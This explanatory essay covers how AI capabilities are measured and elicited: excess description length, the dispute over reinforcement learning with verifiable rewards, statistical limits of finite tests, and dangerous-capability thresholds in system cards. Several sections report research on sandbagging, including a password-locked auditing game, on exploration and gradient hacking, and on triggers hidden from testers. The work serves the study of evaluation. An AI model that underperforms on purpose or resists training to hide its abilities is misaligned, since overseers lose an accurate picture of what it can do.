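Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose measuring how much useful information a model takes from its training examples. If a model gives the right answer a probability p, its surprise at that answer is −log₂ p bits. An answer with a probability of 50 percent costs one bit, and one with a probability of 93 percent costs about 0.1. Excess description length, or EDL, compares the model's surprise during training with its surprise afterwards:

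EDL = Σᵢ ℓᵢ − n × L

Here ℓᵢ is the surprise at the answer to example i just before the model trains on it, n is the number of examples, and L is the average surprise on new questions after training.

Suppose a model trains on 100 yes-or-no questions and starts by guessing, with a loss of one bit per question. If its loss drops to 0.1 bits per question after four examples, its EDL is 4 + 9.6 − 10, or 3.6 bits. If the drop takes 60 examples, its EDL is 60 + 4 − 10, or 54 bits. Comparing scores before and after training would not distinguish the two cases, because the model starts and finishes with the same accuracy in both. The low EDL suggests that training brought out an ability the model already had, and the high EDL suggests that training taught it a new one.

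A single training example can have a large effect if the model only has to select which of its abilities to use. Donoway and colleagues give the case of the question "What is 2 + 2?", to which an acceptable reply might be "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2". If a model can produce all three, one sample answer is enough to show which kind the evaluator wants. More generally, a learner choosing among 1,024 equally likely rules has 10 bits of uncertainty, and one example that fits only one of the rules removes all of it.

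A model needs more examples to learn a task with many parts. If a task involves 50 concepts and each example illustrates one at random, covering them all takes about 225 examples on average. Donoway and colleagues expect each example to add more information as the model approaches full coverage, and less after that. They also warn that early examples may teach only the format of the answer. An evaluator should therefore score only the answer itself. Otherwise, a model that has only learned to begin with "The answer is" will seem to have learned the task.

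Their examples are deliberately simple, but experiments support the contrast. *Bits That Count* reports that when training brings out an existing ability, a few bits in a single example are often enough for a model to reach a large part of its maximum performance. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, researchers trained only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters, out of the vast number of adjustable values in a language model, and recovered up to half of the performance gap between the original model and a fine-tuned one.

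A model's abilities can also become more or less accessible during its development. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) measures the length of the shortest program that gets a model to a chosen level of performance. After the initial training on large amounts of text, strong performance was possible but could require programs of megabytes or gigabytes. After the later stages of training, a program of less than a kilobyte was enough. On this measure, an ability becomes easier to access over training rather than appearing all at once.

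Training that supplies only a little information may still have taught the model the ability. The five-digit code that the robber lacked contains only about 17 bits. A safety evaluator who wants to know what an attacker could do with a model doesn't need to settle whether the training revealed the ability or taught it. The evaluator can ask how much data, skill and computing power the training took, because the danger is equally real either way if an attacker could obtain the same resources. The distinction matters more for questions about the model as it stands, such as whether it held back in an earlier test.

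### How reinforcement learning makes a success routine

Fine-tuning on examples needs somebody to supply good ones. Reinforcement learning needs only a way to score the model's own attempts. In the version called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, a program checks the answers, and training repeats these steps:

1. The model makes several attempts at the same problem.
2. The program gives each attempt a reward of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
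3. The training software compares each reward with the average for the group.
4. It adjusts the model so that the tokens in above-average attempts become more probable and those in below-average attempts become less probable.
5. The adjusted model attempts the next problems.

GRPO, a widely used method, makes the comparison in step 3 with this formula:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ

rᵢ is the reward for attempt i, r̄ is the group's average and σ is its standard deviation. If one attempt in eight succeeds, its A is about 2.65 and each failure's is about −0.38, so the software strongly reinforces the success and slightly discourages the failures. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average and there is nothing to reinforce. The same happens if all eight succeed. As Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) explain in *Exploration Hacking*, equal rewards leave GRPO with no learning signal.

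If a model succeeds at a task 10 percent of the time, about 57 percent of groups of eight attempts will include at least one success, so training can start reinforcing successes almost immediately. If it succeeds only once in a million attempts, about one group in 125,000 will include a success.

A simplified calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that each reinforced success multiplies the odds of success by 1.5, and that failures have no effect:

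| Starting success rate | Successes needed to pass 90% | Average number of runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11 | 38 |
| One in a million | 40 | 3 million |

Training that starts from a success rate of one in a million takes fewer than four times as many successes but about 80,000 times as many runs, and a third of those runs come before the first success. An evaluator who stopped after 1,000 groups of eight runs would have a 99 percent chance of seeing no successes. The model's score would then have stayed at zero throughout, as it would if the model had no chance of success.

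Evaluators can help by giving partial credit, so that failed attempts earn more reward the further they get. They can also fine-tune the model on a few demonstrations first, which may raise its success rate enough for reinforcement learning to improve it further. The result then depends partly on what the model learned from the demonstrations.

### Whether the training adds abilities

In 2025, researchers began to dispute whether reinforcement learning gives models new abilities or only makes existing ones dependable. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models did better with one or a few attempts at each problem, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds. In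 one experiment, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent, while pass@256 gradually fell. On one benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percent more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

The base models might have been guessing, so the researchers read their reasoning on some of the hardest problems the models had solved. In a set of school mathematics questions, the base model answered 25 correctly at least once but in fewer than 5 percent of attempts. For 24 of these, at least one attempt contained valid reasoning. The base models were also fairly likely to produce the trained models' solutions themselves. Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes models better at finding solutions they could already produce but doesn't add new ones. Distillation, in which a model trains on a stronger model's solutions,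 raised pass@k well above the base model's.

If they are right, RLVR is a good test of whether an occasional capability can become a reliable one. But it can also remove some occasional capabilities, so a safety evaluator who tested only the trained model could miss a dangerous success that the base model would sometimes produce.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) objects that a fall in average pass@256 can hide new abilities. The average falls if a model learns to solve five new problems but can no longer solve eight others. The researchers tracked individual problems through training and found that some became solvable after the base model had failed them in all 256 attempts, while a larger number stopped being solvable. When they trained only on problems that the base model had failed in all eight attempts, pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose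 above the base model's.

That still doesn't prove that the base model had no chance of solving the new problems. A model with a one in 1,000 chance of success fails 256 times in a row about 77 percent of the time. Yue and colleagues face the opposite difficulty, because even the random model UNIFORM would eventually produce a correct solution. They reply that their base models succeeded within a realistic number of attempts. The two sides therefore disagree partly about how rarely a model must succeed before it counts as lacking the ability.

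*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning builds new abilities by combining smaller ones. This could explain how training reaches a success that almost never occurs by chance. If a task has six independent parts and a model has a 10 percent chance of getting each one right, its chance of completing the whole task is one in a million. If training on the separate parts raises each chance to 90 percent, the chance of completing the task rises to 53 percent. In the simplified calculation above, training on the parts would take about 230 runs instead of millions. It is hard to call the whole task an occasional capability before this training, even though each part was one.

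Other work from 2026 suggests that the answer depends on what the model can do before training. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a suitable curriculum can extend a model's reasoning beyond that of its base model. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* finds that training is safest on problems the model already often answers correctly. Ability is more easily lost on problems that the base model solves only after repeated attempts, so the paper proposes keeping the model close to its original behaviour on those. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, calls the dispute unresolved. It suggests that reinforcement learning sharpens what a model can already do but may produce new behaviour near the limit of its ability.

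In November 2026, *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* found that RLVR improved performance by changing the probabilities of the final outputs, without reshaping the models' internal representations of errors in arithmetic reasoning. This fits Yue and colleagues' view, but it covers only one kind of representation. Yue and colleagues used base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters in their mathematics experiments, and they say that longer training or tasks with many rounds of interaction might have a different effect.

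### When failure after training is evidence

If training produces the ability, the evaluator knows that the model can at least acquire it under those conditions. It is harder to interpret a model that still fails. The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger has matched each kind of test to the main assumption behind it:

| Test | What the evaluator must assume |
|---|---|
| Prompting without training | The model is not gaming the test |
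| Reinforcement learning | The model is not avoiding the successful behaviour during training |
| Fine-tuning on examples | The model is not interfering with how training changes it |

Researchers say a model is "exploration hacking" when it avoids successful behaviour during reinforcement learning, and "gradient hacking" when it deliberately interferes with how training adjusts it. Hubinger trusts fine-tuning on examples most, because the evaluator chooses the examples and doesn't have to wait for the model to succeed. Reinforcement learning, though, can test tasks that people can judge but can't demonstrate.

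In Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, Josh Clymer is less worried about gradient hacking, which would probably take very advanced abilities, than about "more boring failures". Clymer divides the case for trusting the result into three assumptions:

1. If the model underperforms in the test, it also underperforms in training.
2. Training penalises the underperformance.
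3. The penalty removes it, so that it does not reappear in the test.

All of them can fail even if the model isn't hiding anything.

The assumption that the problem shows up in training can fail when there are few tasks. Suppose an evaluator has ten dangerous tasks and randomly assigns five to training and five to the test. If the model underperforms on only one of the ten, perhaps because it misreads the instructions, there is a 50 percent chance that this task is in the test and training never corrects the problem. Evaluators may also deliberately make the training tasks different from the test tasks to avoid teaching the test, but the more the two sets differ, the less likely a correction is to carry over. Even on the same task, text written by a person differs from text written by the model, so the model may do well when continuing a demonstration and still do badly alone.

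Training may fail to penalise underperformance if the people who guide it can't recognise or produce better work. A grader who can't tell an excellent answer from an adequate one will reward both equally. Demonstrations cause a similar problem if the model could do better than the person demonstrating. A model's best method may also be one that people wouldn't use. In RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, agents checked their scores about eight times as often as the human experts did. Training an agent to copy an expert could replace a method that suits it and worsen its performance. Fine-tuning on human demonstrations tests whether a model can do a task the way people do it, so it may miss an ability to do the task another way.

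Even if training correctly penalizes underperformance, the penalty may be too weak to remove it. Good demonstrations of difficult work are expensive, and a handful may not be enough for the model to learn from. Rare failures have little effect on training because they hardly change the average score. If a model underperforms on one task in 1,000, correcting this would raise its average by at most 0.1 percentage points, yet that task could be the one that matters for safety. Redwood Research gives a more speculative case in which a model develops the ability to learn from experience over a month of work by training on much shorter tasks. Developers might be unable to train it on month-long tasks, in which case they couldn't use training to bring the ability out.

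An evaluator can reduce some of these risks. If the model never seems to attempt a promising strategy, the evaluator can suggest the strategy and check whether the model tries it. Redwood Research recommends testing how well a training method works in general by trying it on models with abilities that researchers have deliberately hidden, since the researchers already know what those models can do.

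### An audit of models that hold back

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) ran such a test as a game in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. A red team prepared five models. Two of them, Cedar and Oak, sandbagged (did worse than they could) on some tasks unless the prompt contained a password that only the red team knew. The password gave no help with the tasks, so the improvement it produced showed how much ability the model was hiding. The other three models were honest, though two had harmless quirks, such as occasionally switching languages. A blue team had to work out which models were sandbagging, and on which tasks, without knowing how many of the five were doing so.

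For the first 160 person-hours, the blue team could not train the models and relied mostly on black-box methods, which use only a model's inputs and outputs. They read records of runs, used other models to look for suspicious mistakes, and tried many prompts to see whether scores would rise. They judged only one model correctly. They suspected all three honest models and wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar".

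Prompting misled the blue team because it also raised the scores of honest models, sometimes by more than it raised Cedar's. Even irrelevant prompts could do this. The team also misjudged Yew, an honest model made by adding layers that did nothing to a copy of a small model the team already trusted. They expected a model of Yew's apparent size to do better, and took its ordinary mistakes, such as repeating commands that had already failed, as signs of sandbagging.

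The blue team also used probes, which are simple classifiers that look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. The probes correctly flagged Cedar on many tasks, but they also gave false alarms on other models, and the team didn't trust them enough to change its verdict.

The team then had another 80 person-hours in which it could train the models. For each task it tried, it took one correct solution by a stronger model, fine-tuned the tested model on it repeatedly, and kept the version that improved most. On every task where Cedar was sandbagging, this raised its performance above the level that the password unlocked. The verdicts changed as follows:

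| Model | Truth | Verdict before training | Verdict after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baobab | Honest | Wrong | Wrong |
| Cedar | Sandbagging | Wrong | Right |
| Maple | Honest | Wrong | Right |
| Oak | Sandbagging | Right | Wrong |
| Yew | Honest | Wrong | Wrong |

Oak sandbagged only on a set of hacking exercises, and the team ran out of time before it could train Oak on them. After the game, the researchers trained Oak on one demonstration from these exercises, and its score rose by about 35 percentage points, which would probably have revealed the sandbagging.

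The same figure shows why gains are difficult to interpret. The password raised Oak's score on the hacking exercises by only 13 points, so the demonstration did much more than release what Oak was hiding. It must also have taught Oak something or brought out ability that the password did not reach. Honest models improved as well. Baobab gained 10 points on difficult science questions, and the small trusted model 10 on reasoning tasks. At noughts and crosses, training took most models close to a perfect score, but the opponent always played the same way, so a model could win by copying the demonstrated moves.

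Suppose, for illustration, that one model in 100 sandbags, and that training raises the scores of all sandbagging models and one in five honest models by at least 10 points. A model that gained that much would have only about a 5 percent chance of being a sandbagger. A safety evaluator would still learn from the gain that the model, or someone with access to it, was closer to the dangerous ability than the original score suggested. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers use training to remove possible sandbagging, which they found easier than detecting it.

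The demonstrations had to match the task closely. Training on one kind of task improved Cedar's performance on most of the others, because Cedar sandbagged broadly, but it didn't improve Oak's hacking score. Training the models to stop refusing requests didn't restore either model's performance. Training on demonstrations worked best in the audit, but it may not be possible if nobody can produce a good solution to the task.

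The audit also can't give a detection rate, because it covered ten models, including five simpler ones from a practice game, and the red team had trained both Cedar and Oak from the same Llama model. The red team directly trained these two to underperform, so they could do so without reasoning about whether to. A model that sandbagged for reasons of its own might reveal them in its written reasoning, or it might resist training in a way these two didn't.

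Reinforcement learning is more vulnerable to such resistance because it depends on what the model attempts. In April 2026, Jang and colleagues showed that models built to resist it can do so. However, monitoring the models' outputs and adding random noise to their parameters both revealed the resistance, and fine-tuning on good examples quickly restored their performance.

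## What a limited number of runs can establish

Evaluators often want to conclude from a limited number of runs that a model always succeeds at a task or that it never does. No number of runs can prove either claim, but enough of them can show that failures, or successes, are rare.

### Always and never

Suppose a model completes a task n times without failing. If its runs are independent and its true failure rate is f, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − f)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that would still give a clean record 5 percent of the time is:

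f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the 95 percent upper bound. If the true failure rate were any higher, the evaluator would have had at least a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure.

| Runs without a failure | The failure rate could still be |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

A buyer who wants evidence that a model fails no more than 1 percent of the time therefore needs 299 clean runs. A model that fails once in 1,000 runs has only a 74 percent chance of passing that test. If the buyer allows one failure, the test needs 473 runs, but the same model's chance of passing rises to 92 percent. The scoring also has to be nearly perfect, which is one of METR's reasons for not publishing a 99 percent time horizon.

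When every run fails, the same formula gives an upper limit on the success rate. After 100 failures, the success rate could still be about 3 percent, and at that rate an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would almost certainly succeed at least once. Even at a success rate of 0.3 percent, which would produce 100 failures in a row about 74 percent of the time, the attacker would have a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once. To show that the chance of any success in 1,000 attempts is at most 5 percent, an evaluator would need about 58,000 runs, all of them failures.

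Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts at The Last Ones. The standard 95 percent confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 0.3 percent to 45 percent, so Kimi K3 might finish the attack once in hundreds of attempts or almost half the time.

Like pass^k, these limits apply only to the conditions of the test. To support a claim about a whole kind of task, each run must use a new task drawn at random from that kind.

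### Average performance over a family of tasks

*Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026) defines a capability as a property of a model's behaviour over a whole family of tasks. For addition, the family is every pair of numbers, and any benchmark contains only some of them. The capability might be the model's average accuracy over the family, its accuracy on the worst task, or the number of tasks it gets wrong. Wu and colleagues work out which of these an evaluator can learn from a limited number of tests.

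Average accuracy is the easiest property to estimate. A standard statistical bound shows that about 740 randomly chosen questions are enough to get within five percentage points of it with 95 percent confidence. This holds however large the family of questions is and however the model works, because a random sample tends to include errors in proportion to how common they are. The evaluator has to sample from the same mix of questions the model will face in use.

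If a model will work in several environments, such as different companies, the evaluator may want to know its average accuracy in each. Wu and colleagues prove that when the environments have nothing in common, the number of tests must grow at least in proportion to the number of environments. In their proof, each environment contains a single question, which the model gets right slightly more or slightly less than half the time. Answers in one environment then provide no information about the others. Finding only the worst environment takes about as many tests, because any environment could be the worst.

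Testing a model for several environments takes fewer runs when the environments overlap. Suppose 70 percent of requests at one shop are for refunds and 30 percent are for cancellations, while another shop has the opposite mix. An evaluator can test the model on a shared pool with equal numbers of both. To estimate accuracy at the first shop, the evaluator weights each refund result by 1.4 and each cancellation result by 0.6. For the second shop, the evaluator reverses the weights.

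Wu and colleagues measure how far an environment p is from the shared pool q with a quantity called the χ² (chi-squared) divergence:

χ²(p‖q) = Σ q(z) × (p(z)/q(z) − 1)²

The sum covers every kind of question z. For each shop, the divergence is 0.16. V is the divergence of the environment furthest from the pool, when the evaluator has chosen the pool to make that divergence as small as possible. The number of tests needed is then, up to a constant:

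(1 + V) × log(m/δ) / ε²

Here m is the number of environments, ε is the acceptable error and δ is the acceptable chance of exceeding it. For the two shops, 1 + V is only 1.16. For m environments with nothing in common, 1 + V equals m, so sharing a pool saves nothing. The logarithm arises because every estimate must be accurate at once, and Wu and colleagues prove that some extra sampling for this is unavoidable.

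### Errors where nobody looks

Perfect performance is much harder to establish. It matters for rule-like tasks such as arithmetic or following a formal specification, where one wrong answer disproves the claim that the model always gets them right. Wu and colleagues show that black-box tests can't establish it in general. A simplified version of their argument is:

1. A flawless model makes no errors. A flawed one is identical except that it gives wrong answers on a block of 2M + 1 consecutive inputs, at a random place among N possible inputs.
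2. An evaluator who runs T tests has at most a T × (2M + 1)/N chance of testing any input in the block. If this is no more than a quarter, the evaluator misses the block at least three-quarters of the time.
3. When that happens, both models have given exactly the same answers.
4. The flawless model makes 0 errors and the flawed one makes 2M + 1, so any estimate of the number of errors must be wrong by more than M for at least one of them.
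5. If the evaluator is equally likely to face either model, the estimate will be that far off at least three-eighths of the time.

There are 10²⁰ ordered pairs of whole numbers with up to ten digits. If a model adds incorrectly on a block of a trillion consecutive pairs, a million tests have at most a 1 percent chance of finding an error. Choosing each test based on earlier answers doesn't help, because those answers are all correct until a test falls inside the block.

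The model in this example is still right 99.999999 percent of the time, so most buyers would never notice the flaw. But someone who knew where the block was could produce an error every time. The hidden passwords in the sandbagging audit worked similarly, changing the models' behaviour only on prompts the blue team had no reason to try.

The flaw also doesn't have to make the model much more complicated, because it takes only two comparisons to check whether the input is above the start of the block and below the end. Wu and colleagues prove their result for small logic circuits, and it holds even when the evaluator runs more tests than there are bits in the circuit's description. They expect similar limits for neural networks but don't prove them, and they don't show that ordinary training produces such flaws. A trained model's errors may follow patterns that testers can find, such as getting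 worse as sums get longer, but an evaluator who relies on this is making an assumption about where the errors are.

A few tests can be enough to show whether a model is reliable if the evaluator can make the right assumption about what it computes. Wu and colleagues use the example of parity functions, which give whether the number of 1s among certain digits of a string of 0s and 1s is odd. Any two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all strings. So if an evaluator knows that a model computes some parity function, and it is the wrong one, ten random tests have a 99.9 percent chance of exposing the error.

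Addition could become testable in the same way. Suppose an evaluator could establish, by looking inside a model, that it adds column by column, using the same rule each time. The rule takes two digits and a carry of 0 or 1, so it has only 200 possible inputs. Testing all 200 would cover sums of any length, provided the model also moved correctly from column to column. Even a million correct sums would not support the same conclusion without evidence about how the model works.

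### When one success is enough

Many users don't need a model to succeed every time. One success is enough if they can easily make many attempts and have a reliable way to identify a correct result.

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, measured how far repeated attempts could take the models of that time. They called the share of problems that a model solves at least once its coverage, which is the same as pass@k. These are some of their results:

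| Model | Problems | One attempt | Many attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | Software issues | 15.9% | 56% (250 attempts) |
| Gemma-2B | Programming contests | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000 attempts) |
| Pythia-160M | Mathematics | 0.27% | 57% (10,000 attempts) |

The best system at the time solved 43 percent of the software issues with one attempt each, fewer than DeepSeek solved with 250 attempts each. Repeated attempts could also cost less than a single attempt with another model. Five attempts per issue with DeepSeek solved 29.6 percent of the issues for $10.80 in total, while one attempt per issue with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using the same surrounding software, solved 26.7 percent for $51. The Pythia result may partly reflect guessing, because the researchers checked only the final answers.

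As with Codex, extra attempts help only if someone can identify the correct one. In mathematics, a model can write its proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A proof that passes is just as good if the model failed 9,999 times first, and there is no need to find it again.

Brown and colleagues also tried to select answers to word problems without such a checker. Increasing the number of attempts from 100 to 10,000 raised the coverage of a small Llama model from 82.9 to 98.4 percent. But when they chose a final answer by majority vote or with a model trained to score answers, the largest improvement in accuracy was from 40.5 to 41.4 percent. The extra correct answers were too rare to win a vote, and the scoring model didn't pick them out.

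An imperfect checker also becomes less useful as successes become rarer. Suppose one attempt in 10,000 is correct, and a checker accepts every correct attempt and one in every 1,000 wrong attempts. Only about 9 percent of the attempts it accepts will be correct. A few software tests may therefore be good enough for checking a model that usually succeeds but not one that rarely does.

Later work has tried to predict coverage without making all the attempts. The usual method fits a power-law curve to coverage at small numbers of attempts, then extends it to larger ones. In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) note that the fitted points aren't independent, because they come from the same runs, and that a curve that fits small numbers of attempts may not fit large ones. They instead estimate how success rates vary between problems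 and calculate coverage from that, making more attempts on the hardest problems because these largely determine how coverage grows once the model has solved the easy ones. Using 10,000 runs in total, they predicted the results of 10,000 runs per problem more accurately than earlier methods did.

Kazdan and colleagues assume that each problem has a fixed success rate above zero, which implies that a model will eventually solve every problem. But some problems may be beyond it. In the experiments by Brown and colleagues, the Pythia models solved none of the programming-contest problems in 10,000 attempts at each, which is consistent with any success rate from zero to about 0.03 percent. The method also excludes agents that learn from their failed attempts, because their chance of success may change from one attempt to the next.

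### Harm from a single output

One success can also be enough to cause harm. If a model gives one dangerous answer in a million and receives a million requests a day, it will give one dangerous answer a day on average. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, looked for such answers by putting 313 harmful requests to five small models that had been through safety training. They used no jailbreaks. The table shows the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer:

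| Model | One answer at temperature zero | 10,000 answers at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

An evaluator who collected one answer per request would have rated the Llama and Qwen models equally safe. However, the results depend on the automated judge that labelled the answers. If a judge wrongly labelled one in 10,000 harmless answers as harmful, and its mistakes were independent, it would flag at least one answer for 63 percent of requests after 10,000 answers to each, even if the model never gave a harmful one.

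Collecting 10,000 answers to every request is expensive, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, then correct for the change. Suppose a particular harmful answer has a probability of one in ten in the altered model but one in 10,000 in the original. Each time the altered model produces it, the evaluator counts it as a thousandth of an occurrence. In 500 answers, it would appear about 50 times, which counts as 0.05 occurrences. Dividing by 500 gives an estimate of one in 10,000. A sample of 500 answers from the original model would usually not include that harmful answer.

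The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer answers. The method needs access to the model's internals, and the altered model must be able to produce every harmful answer that the original might. Each estimate also applies to only one wording of a request, and even harmless rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

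### Forecasting rare behaviour

Developers also want to know what will happen when users send many more requests than evaluators can test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tries to predict this from a small sample of requests. It measures the probability that the model will respond to each one with the unwanted behaviour. Most of these probabilities are tiny, but the largest follow a pattern, which the paper extrapolates to larger numbers of requests.

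They convert each probability p into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

They then take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of how rare it is among the requests. According to a branch of statistics called extreme value theory, the highest scores should fall close to a straight line under fairly general conditions. Extending the line gives the highest probability to expect among a larger number of requests. In this invented example, the evaluator tests 1,000 requests and forecasts the last two rows:

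| Number of requests | Highest probability to expect |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.03% |
| 1,000 | 1.8% |
| 10,000 | 14% |
| 100,000 | 37% |

No request in the test had more than about a 2 percent chance of producing the behaviour, but one of the next 100,000 requests might produce it more than a third of the time.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86 percent of the time. They report that, across all settings, 72 percent of forecasts were this accurate and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28 percent were wrong by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude. The forecasts were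 too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores instead of only the highest.

To save computing power, most of these tests measured the probability of one particular sentence or keyword, although a model could word the same instructions in many other ways. A smaller test sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether they contained a keyword. The forecasts were right three-quarters of the time about whether the highest probability would exceed 50 percent.

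The forecasts assume that future requests will resemble the tested ones. Attackers who adapt to the model's answers may break this assumption, and the researchers didn't test such attackers. The line depends on only ten scores, so an unusual sample can change it considerably. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts for up to about 1,000 times as many requests as they had tested, but a popular model may receive billions a day. The method also assumes that the worst requests continue a pattern visible in the sample. A model that misbehaved only when it saw a secret password would show no sign of it otherwise, so the line would miss the danger, just as random tests miss a hidden block of errors.

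More recent methods still depend on which requests the evaluator considers. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that starts with randomly generated prompts, keeps those that produce the most extreme responses, generates similar prompts and repeats. If each round keeps the most extreme tenth, the prompts left after three rounds correspond to the most extreme one in 1,000 randomly generated prompts. With as few as 200 tests, the researchers could estimate how often models produced extremely long responses. But the estimates changed substantially when they generated the prompts differently, so they recommend using the results to compare models, not to predict how often users will see the behaviour.

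### Attempts and thresholds for dangerous capabilities

In system cards, the reports where developers publish safety test results, the number of attempts and the way successes are counted vary from test to test, even within one card. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) scores hacking ability in several ways. ExploitBench combines five attempts at each of 41 flaws in the software that runs code in Google's Chrome browser. SRE-Bench, in which models work out how a program functions without seeing its source code, counts a task as solved if any of four attempts succeeds. OpenAI also reports success on single attempts, and noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the release, gives the figures. For CyScenarioBench, a set of ten long hacking tasks, the security company Irregular reported both the number of tasks solved at least once and the average success rate.

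| Test and measure | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench, one attempt | 88.0% | 55.9% |
| SRE-Bench, at least one of four | 99.2% | 68.7% |
| CyScenarioBench, average success | 59% | 27% |
| CyScenarioBench, solved at least once | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

The gap between the two measures helps show whether a model's capability is reliable or occasional. If all the SRE-Bench tasks had been equally hard for Sol, four attempts would have raised its score from 55.9 percent to about 96 percent. It actually rose to 68.7 percent, so Sol could solve some tasks reliably and others hardly ever.

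ExploitBench gives full credit for a task if any of the five attempts takes complete control of the target program. Otherwise, it counts how many of 16 intermediate achievements appeared in at least one attempt. As in the aircraft tests, a model could therefore get partial credit for achievements that it never combined in a single run. Astra scored 100 percent, though OpenAI warns that the model may have learned about some of the flaws in training.

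Five attempts are enough to find a common ability but not to rule out a rare one. A model that fails all five could still have a success rate of up to 45 percent on that task. If it failed all 205 runs across the 41 flaws, the upper bound on its average success rate would be about 1.5 percent, but its rate on an individual flaw could be much higher. OpenAI describes its results as a lower bound on what the model can do, since better prompts, further training or longer runs might improve its performance.

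For biological risks, OpenAI compares average scores with those of human experts. The threshold on one test of laboratory troubleshooting is 36.4 percent, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. On another test, the threshold is 80 percent, the score from taking the experts' most common answer to each question. Astra scored 63.3 percent on that test but refused many questions. Counting each refusal as correct raised its score to 90 percent. With refusals counted this way, Astra passed three of four such thresholds, and OpenAI decided to treat it as able to give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

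OpenAI's highest threshold for hacking does not require a particular success rate. A model reaches it if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026) said the company could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. The system card, published in September, concludes that Astra had. In one expert-supervised test, Astra took 29 hours to develop a working attack on a web browser that lacked some of its usual protections, then another 12 hours to adapt it to the official version.

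A low success rate at writing exploits would not make a model much less dangerous. Once the model has written one that works, an attacker can keep using it to break into systems reliably, at least until someone fixes the flaw.

In one of OpenAI's tests of Astra's defences, attackers adjust their approach over several messages, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of n attempts. This is pass^k with safe behaviour counted as success. In a separate evaluation of misaligned behaviour, OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Even if a particular kind of misbehaviour never appeared in that many independent tasks, it could still occur about once in 18,000 tasks. According to a later note on the card's alignment tests, "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

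Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research concerns whether a model could replace the company's own researchers, and Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 5 was not close to doing so. *Section 2*, an online summary of Anthropic's earlier tests of Claude Mythos Preview, lists research tasks scored in several ways, including the best result, the average and the pass rate. On a task to speed up a piece of code, Claude Opus 4.5's best result was 252 times faster, while the newer Opus 4.6's was 190 times faster. On a task to speed up the training of a language model, Opus 4.6's average was twice its predecessor's. A best result tends to rise with the number of attempts and may come from one lucky run, so comparing models by their best results is fair only if each had the same number of attempts.
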